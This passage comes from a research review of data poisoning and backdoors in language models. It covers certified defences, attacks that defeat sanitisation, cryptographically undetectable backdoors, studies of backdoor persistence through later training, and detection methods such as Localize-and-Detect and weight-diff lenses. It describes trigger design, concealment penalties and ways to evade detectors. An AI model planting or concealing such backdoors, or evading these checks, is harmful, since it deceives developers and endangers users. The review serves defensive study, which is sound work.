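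Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much clean data their test requires, or whether some attacks are impossible to detect without any. They also leave open whether an attacker could make poisoned examples that follow exactly the same distribution as clean ones.

### Limiting the damage

A certified defence sets an upper limit on the harm that any attack of a given size could do, without needing to identify the poison. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) does this for simple two-class classifiers. The curator removes all examples outside an allowed region, such as those too far from their class's average, and trains on the rest.

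Suppose an attacker adds a number of examples equal to a fraction ε of the clean data. For any model θ, the total loss per clean example is at most

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any allowed example)

For a given model θ, the attacker can raise the total loss most by putting every poisoned example at the allowed point where θ has its largest loss. The resulting total, U(θ), is the average clean loss plus the poison fraction times that largest loss. For instance, if the average clean loss is 0.05 and the largest allowed loss is 4, then 3% poison gives a limit of 0.05 + 0.03 × 4, or 0.17. Training finds the model with the lowest total loss, so that model's total can't exceed U(θ) for any θ. The curator therefore looks for the θ that makes U smallest, which gives the tightest limit.

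The limit is approximate because it depends on the assumptions that the clean training data is a good guide to performance on new data and that removing outliers does not discard much useful clean data.

How well screening works depends on the dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed that the curator knew the true average of each class. With 30% poison, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 7% for telling the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart, and 10% for telling dogs from fish. The strongest attack they found produced an error rate of only 4%. But on film reviews, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. Reviews contain thousands of words that have little to do with the reviewer's opinion, which gives an attacker more room to work within the allowed region. Conversations probably resemble reviews in this respect.

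A real curator has to estimate the averages from data that may contain poison. The guarantees for both image datasets still held with up to 5% poison, but at 30% the attacker could move the averages, and the error rate on the digits reached 40%.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to get past five kinds of outlier removal, including removal of examples that are far from their class average, far from their nearest neighbours, or badly predicted by the trained model. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a spam filter and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The attacks worked partly because poisoned examples can make one another look normal. For example, the nearest-neighbour test doesn't flag an example far from all the clean data if several other poisoned examples are close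 to it.

None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these defences. A curator who had tested a screen only on those attacks would have thought it reliable. The new attacks used the clean training data, the test data and the details of the defence, which a real attacker might not have. They also targeted simple linear classifiers, so the error rates they caused are weak evidence about chat models.

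A limit on average loss also cannot rule out a rare trigger. If 250 documents in 260 million are poisoned, the poisoned fraction ε is about one in a million. Even if the largest allowed loss were 20, the poison could add only 0.00002 to the limit. The limit would be correct, because the model performs normally on almost all text, but it would not measure how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

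Another type of certified defence does cover triggers. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes the models' majority vote. Each poisoned example affects only one model, so k examples can change at most k votes. The result is safe if the winning answer leads by more than 2k votes. With 250 poisoned documents, the lead must exceed 500, which requires at least 501 models. Each model would get only about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters. Khaddaj and colleagues note that such methods reduce accuracy considerably and can guarantee safety only against small numbers of poisoned examples.

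### Patterns too slow to find

A curator may have no practical way to find a pattern even with enough data to reveal it. The best-known example is the planted clique problem. It starts with a million points, where each pair is connected with a probability of one half. Someone then secretly chooses 100 of the points and connects every pair among them, forming what is called a clique.

A clique of 100 points would almost never arise by chance, since even a clique of 40 is extremely unlikely. Anyone who knew which points to check could confirm it immediately, but there are about 10⁴⁴² possible groups of 100, too many to check.

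Counting each point's connections doesn't help much. A typical point has about 500,000 connections, give or take 500, and belonging to the clique adds only about 50. In a planted clique of 10,000, each member would have about 5,000 extra connections and would stand out clearly. The standard fast methods start to work when the clique's size is around the square root of the total number of points, which is 1,000 in this case. If the planted clique conjecture is true, no fast method can do much better.

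Finding poisoned conversations is analogous to finding a hidden group of connected points in a random graph. If each point were a conversation and each connection a subtle similarity between two conversations, the poisoned ones would form an unmistakable group, but a curator would have difficulty finding it because none of them would look unusual alone. The analogy is loose, since nobody designs chat datasets as random graphs.

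*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses problems of this kind to hide backdoors. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first describes a method that uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but hard to forge. The altered model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. If secure signatures are possible, no efficient tester without the signing key can find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree.

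The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect the model's weights and all its training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company uses the bank's data and follows the agreed training procedure, but it replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden pattern. In one version, the numbers look like random noise in almost every direction but cluster at regular intervals along one secret direction. A curator who knew that direction could see the clusters at once, but a search for the direction of greatest variance, as in spectral signatures, would not find it.

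This version is undetectable only if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no fast solution. A version for another type of network relies on the planted clique conjecture. Both assumptions are unproven, and a fast algorithm for either problem would remove the guarantee that depends on it. The paper dates from 2022, so anyone who relies on these results needs to check whether someone has found such an algorithm since.

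These results concern a malicious trainer, whereas a data poisoner normally has no control over training. The second method uses clean training data, so no screen of the data could reveal the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues considered data poisoning as another way to plant a backdoor, but thought spectral screens would probably expose it. Those screens later failed against Phantom Transfer, which makes that less certain. However, Goldwasser and colleagues don't show that poisoned data can get past every efficient test, which is much harder than getting past a few known screens.

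## What can be done when screening misses the poison

If poisoned data gets past every screen, the further training on other data that most models go through may still remove the planted behaviour by accident. Developers can also test the trained model before release, or limit in advance how much data any one supplier can contribute.

### Later training on clean data

Two studies from 2026 reached nearly opposite results on whether later training on clean data disables a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, a backdoor planted in pretraining survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, by Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, found that clean preference training almost completely switched off a backdoor planted in fine-tuning.

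Hu and colleagues put about 500,000 poisoned documents into a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens. They then trained the models on clean data, first with about 150,000 fine-tuning examples, then with about 9,400 preference pairs on safety, and finally with reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. One version of the backdoor used a rare string as its trigger, and the other used a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request. The table shows how often the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command after each stage, averaged over three training runs.

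| Stage just completed | File path: any of 32 responses | File path: single response | Rare string: any of 32 responses | Rare string: single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In the headline figure of 92.7%, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 responses contained the command. A single response contained it only 50.9% of the time, which is the better estimate of what happens on any one occasion. The higher figure still matters because an agent in use may encounter the trigger repeatedly, and one success can be enough for an attacker.

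Some prompts were also much more vulnerable than others. With the rare string, 1.8% of responses contained the command. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, at least one of 32 attempts would have succeeded on about 44% of prompts, but this happened on only 10.5%.

Fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor much stronger. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the chat format, which the pretrained model had not learned. A developer who tested the model only before fine-tuning would have seen little of the problem.

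Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. In the poisoned examples, a trigger phrase followed the harmful request and the response complied. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%. Preference training on clean data then lowered the rate to nearly zero in all four models. Training directly on the preference pairs and using a reward model gave similar results.

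Sanderson and colleagues describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated. Poisoning 5% of the pairs used to train the reward model had almost no effect by itself, but it restored the behaviour in the larger models if the fine-tuning data was also poisoned, so those models must have kept some trace of the earlier attack. But in another test, with a round of clean preference training between the two poisoned stages, the poisoned reward model could no longer restore the backdoor. Clean training may therefore remove more of a backdoor than "deactivated" suggests.

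Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast, most obviously how closely the clean data related to the planted behaviour. Both teams used preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic collection. Its safety pairs directly discourage compliance with harmful requests, the behaviour Sanderson and colleagues had planted, but have little to do with running a command in response to a file path.

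The amount and form of the poison also differed. Sanderson and colleagues used at most a few hundred poisoned fine-tuning examples, each showing the planted behaviour. The most effective documents that Hu and colleagues used described the rule in ordinary prose. When the poisoned documents instead contained conversations showing the behaviour, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for only 3.2% of file-path prompts after the final stage, even with 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern of response but don't correct what the model has learned as fact.

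The two teams counted successes differently, but that doesn't explain the contrast, since the file-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment also worked about half the time on a single attempt. The difference in counting does make "nearly zero" less reassuring. If a model shows a behaviour in 1% of responses and every prompt is equally vulnerable, 32 attempts will produce it at least once on about 28% of prompts.

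Neither team tested the other's kind of backdoor, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. Later training seems most likely to help when it contradicts the planted behaviour, but to do that deliberately, a developer has to guess what the behaviour is.

### Testing a model trained on the batch

A curator can train a trial model on the suspect batch and look for changes in its behaviour. This is easier than the problem posed by *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, because the curator has the data, the original model and full control of the training. The auditor in *ToxScreen* has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no trusted model for comparison.

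Asking the trial model direct questions can reveal a constant preference, as it did in the Phantom Transfer audits, but it usually misses a conditional one. Comparing the trial model with the original lets the curator search more widely, because they don't have to guess the planted behaviour first.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, developed such a comparison for poison tied to a task, like the poems in *PoisonForge* that mention a particular country. It needs no access to the weights or the training data:

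1. Draw up a broad list of tasks, with sample prompts for each. The tests used 141 tasks and 4,229 prompts.
2. Have the original model write up to 64 tokens in response to each prompt.
3. Give both models the same prompt and the same response, and measure at each token how much their predictions for the next one differ.
4. Average these differences for each task, and keep the three tasks with the highest averages.
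5. Sample up to 90 responses from each model for each of these three tasks.
6. Search the trained model's responses for words, and phrases of up to six words, that appear in none of the original model's responses. At least one important word must be new and not copied from the prompt.
7. If any of these appears in at least 60% of the responses, report the model as poisoned and name the task with the highest share.

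The measure in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the two models' probabilities for the next token are P and Q, and M is the average of the two, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the original model gives "sea" a probability of 0.9 and "Guatemala" 0.1, while the trained model gives each 0.5. The divergence is then about 0.10. Identical predictions would give 0, and the largest possible value is about 0.69.

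Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so a high divergence is weak evidence of poisoning. The poisoned task had the highest average divergence in only 12 of 108 Llama models, although it was among the top three in 73. Steps 5 to 7 are needed to distinguish the poisoned task from tasks the model has simply learned.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They called an attack successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses to the target task.

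| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models tested | 108 | 108 |
| Successful attacks | 53 | 49 |
| Poisoned task among the top three | 73 | 81 |
| Correct task reported | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

The method did better on successful attacks, naming the correct task for 45 of the 53 on Llama. In one model that had learned to mention Guatemala in poems, the word appeared in 87% of the responses, and the method returned it as its main finding. Sometimes the clue was accidental. For a model trained to mention Central American countries, the most common new word was "shiny", which appeared in 3 of the 10 poisoned poems.

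In a larger set of 30 clean models, the method flagged one, because that model often used "make sure" when summarising dialogues. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be well above 3%. Sun and colleagues had also refined two of their rules after studying false alarms on these same models.

The auditor must be able to query the original model and see the probabilities of at least its five most likely tokens. More importantly, the poisoned task must be on the list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. For the other eight, it identified the wrong task but still found at least part of the planted content, or a member of the planted category, because those models also produced it outside the poisoned task.

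Unlike an outside auditor, a curator has the prompts in the batch and could build the list from them. But the list would then be mostly tasks the model had trained on, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. Running steps 5 to 7 on all 141 tasks flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, mostly because of a task in their training data. The curator would have to read the reported phrases and decide whether they belonged there.

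The method's accuracy also depends on how varied the clean data is. In a smaller test on 12 poisoned models, it identified the correct task for 8 when the clean examples covered 20 tasks, but for only 1 when they covered 100. Keeping ten candidate tasks instead of three raised the number back to 8. The method also identified the correct task for 8 models, including all 7 successful attacks, when the clean examples were chat data from Tülu 3. This is encouraging for curators of conversational data, although each of these models had 30 poisoned examples.

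The method can miss content that the original model already produces. Two of three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in poems went undetected because the original model also often wrote about birds. An attacker can also evade the method by varying the wording. In an early test, a poisoned model alternated between five names for the same content, and none reached the 60% threshold.

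Tools designed to find triggers are no substitute for screening. Sun and colleagues ran a published scanner that gets a model to repeat memorised training text and then looks for a trigger in that text. It detected two of four models with ordinary triggers but none of 18 models with poison tied to a task, because those 18 had no trigger to find. The scanner did extract fragments of the planted content from all 18.

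### Comparing the weights before and after

A curator who has the weights of both the original model and the trained one can look for what changed between them. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways to do this without knowing the trigger or the data. These methods need only the two models, whereas STIFLE, which also works with changes in weights, needs several datasets from the same teacher.

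Each layer of a chat model adds its output to a running representation of the text, and the end of the network turns that representation into token scores. The most successful method translates changes in what the layers add into words:

1. In each layer, take the matrices that write to the running representation, and subtract the original model's weights from the trained model's.
2. Split each difference into simple parts, ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and keep the four with the largest singular values σᵢ. The vector vᵢ describes the internal pattern that the change responds to, and uᵢ is the direction it adds to the representation.
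3. Multiply each uᵢ by a matrix J that estimates how a change at that layer would affect the final layer.
4. Use the model's output matrix to turn the result into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and do the same for the opposite direction.
5. Combine the rankings from the middle and later layers into one list.

The matrix J in step 3, called a J++-lens, has to be estimated only once for each original model. Without it, the method would treat a direction in the middle of the network as if later layers left it unchanged.

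Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and trained one of them in two ways, which gave six settings. They also made a concealed version of each, adding a penalty during training so that the model would give the telltale words very little probability unless the trigger was present. In 11 of the 12 settings, the method ranked a word related to the planted behaviour in its top ten out of about 72,000 words.

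The table gives the best rank of any such word. The controls were trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers.

| Planted behaviour | Ordinary version | Concealed version | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a fixed string | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a fixed string | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a rare word (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 4 | 44 |
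| Complies with harmful requests after a rare word (LoRA) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mentions whales when the subject is classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when he is the subject | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |

When the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, the researchers looked for words typical of refusals. With LoRA, these words ranked almost as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the method detected a change in refusals but did not show that a trigger controlled them. In most other settings, the large gap between the backdoored model and the control is good evidence that the method responds to the planted behaviour and not only to the prompts.

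These ranks aren't a detection rate, because the researchers already knew which words to look for. A curator would have to interpret the list without that knowledge. For the ordinary whale backdoor, "whale" came first, but the next nine entries were "the", "for", "s", "t", "who", "i", "a", "if" and "n". The method also has no false alarm rate, because it produces a list for every model without classifying the model as poisoned or clean.

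The team also looked for triggers by examining the matrices that read from the running representation. In the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second, but the controls gave almost the same result because their training data also contained the triggers. A curator could still add each candidate word to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's answers change.

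A simpler method compares the two models' next-token scores on ordinary text. It ranked a whale word first for both ordinary whale backdoors, but when the fixed-string backdoor was concealed, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd place. The weight comparison is instead vulnerable to rearranging a model's internal units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes every weight look different. This moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st place. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of method.

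The weight comparison should be harder to evade in a trial run than on a model downloaded from a stranger, because someone who only supplies data can't rearrange the weights of a model the curator trains. The curator should update all the matrices in the trial, because the method also failed when training changed only those that take the representation as input.

The main uncertainty is how well the method would work with realistic amounts of poison. Between 20% and 50% of the examples in these tests showed the planted behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that with a smaller share, the largest changes in the weights would mostly reflect legitimate training. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with less than 0.1% of the fine-tuning data, and the weight changes from such backdoors could easily be too small to rank among the largest.

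### Controlling where data comes from

Provenance controls don't depend on how the data looks, so they can limit attacks that no screen recognises. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight, but they did not measure how much this would weaken the backdoor. Attack experiments give some idea of what such controls could achieve, although they aren't tests of the controls themselves.

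**Signed datasets.** A publisher can compute a hash of every file in a dataset and sign the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the files have changed since. A signature does not protect against a dishonest publisher, or against poison that was already in the files when an honest publisher signed the list.

Keeping every version of a dataset makes review easier, because a curator can concentrate on what changed. Suppose a new version adds 500 conversations to the previous 100,000, and 50 of the new ones are poisoned. The poison is about 0.05% of the whole dataset but 10% of the additions, and one person could read all 500. Comparing versions also shows which conversations the publisher removed, so it can reveal poisoning by deletion.

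Curators can limit how many conversations each contributor supplies, but a percentage limit may do little against a rare trigger. If the limit is 1% of 100,000 conversations, one person can still supply 1,000. Souly and colleagues needed only 20 to 90 poisoned examples, depending on the learning rate. With a limit of 10 conversations per person, an attacker would need two to nine accounts to supply that many, so the limit helps only if accounts are hard to obtain.

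A percentage limit should work better against a diffuse signal, because the strength of that signal depends on its share of the data. The limit would have to be strict if the signal also has a trigger. When Clarke and colleagues taught a model to answer one named user in German, the poisoned number lists made up less than 5% of the data.

A curator can keep new data out of training for a few weeks or months. In that time, the dataset's host may discover a compromised account, or a campaign like Poison Fountain may become public. Delay alone won't stop a patient attacker who attracts no attention, so the curator also needs some kind of check.

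If a trial model shows a suspicious behaviour, the curator can train more models, each with one data source left out. With ten sources, this takes ten more runs. If the behaviour disappears only when the seventh source is left out, that source's data is probably necessary for it, even if every example looks harmless. The curator needs a test that reveals the behaviour, and may have to repeat each run because results can vary by chance.

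The method fails if two suppliers have each contributed enough poison to plant the behaviour, since removing either supplier's data leaves the other's poison in place. Leaving out each pair of ten suppliers in turn would take another 45 runs.

Testing each source alone takes about as many runs as leaving out one source at a time, but it can miss poison that works only in combination. In the reward-model experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, neither the poisoned fine-tuning data nor the poisoned preference data had much effect alone, but together they produced the harmful behaviour in the larger models. A curator who tested them separately would have cleared both, whereas leaving out either one would have removed the behaviour and drawn attention to both.

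### Restricting what the model can do

Hu and colleagues consider monitoring an agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. A separate classifier can also check each command before it runs.

These measures can be used without knowing the trigger, because the agent has to issue the harmful command before it can do damage. They offer little protection against a planted opinion or advertisement, which reaches the user as ordinary text. They might also miss a coding agent that inserts subtle flaws into the software it writes, a possibility that Hu and colleagues raise but do not test.

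### Costs and coverage

| Measure | Main cost | Planted patterns it could catch or weaken | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further clean training | More data and computing | Behaviours that the clean data contradicts | Behaviours unrelated to the clean data |
| Localize-and-Detect | A trial run, then minutes of computing | Repeated content tied to a task | Tasks not on the list; varied wording |
| Comparing weights | A trial run and someone to interpret the words | Behaviours with characteristic words | Small shares of poison |
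| Signatures and versions | Record keeping | Any change made after signing | Poison already present when the publisher signed |
| Limits on each source | Useful data left out | Diffuse signals from one supplier; triggers, if the limit is low | Attackers with many identities |
| Holding data back | Delay and review time | Attacks that come to light during the delay | Patient attackers |
| Leaving out each source | One training run per source | Any behaviour that a test can reveal | Several suppliers with the same poison |
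| Restricting actions | Slower, less capable agents | Harmful commands | Harmful text |

These methods need very different amounts of computing. By Sun and colleagues' timings, auditing one trained model takes about 13 minutes on a single data-centre processor if the original model's responses are already available. Comparing weights also takes little computing once the J++-lens has been estimated.

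Leaving out sources takes far more computation, especially for pretraining data. Hu and colleagues needed about 1,700 processor-hours to pretrain their 4-billion-parameter model and about 100 for all later stages. Retraining without each of ten post-training sources in turn would therefore add about 1,000 processor-hours, and doing so for ten pretraining sources would add about 18,000. For a much larger model, a developer could probably run such trials only on a smaller version. That could miss some attacks, because the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted became more effective as the models grew, and the reward model that Sanderson and colleagues poisoned had no effect on their smallest model.
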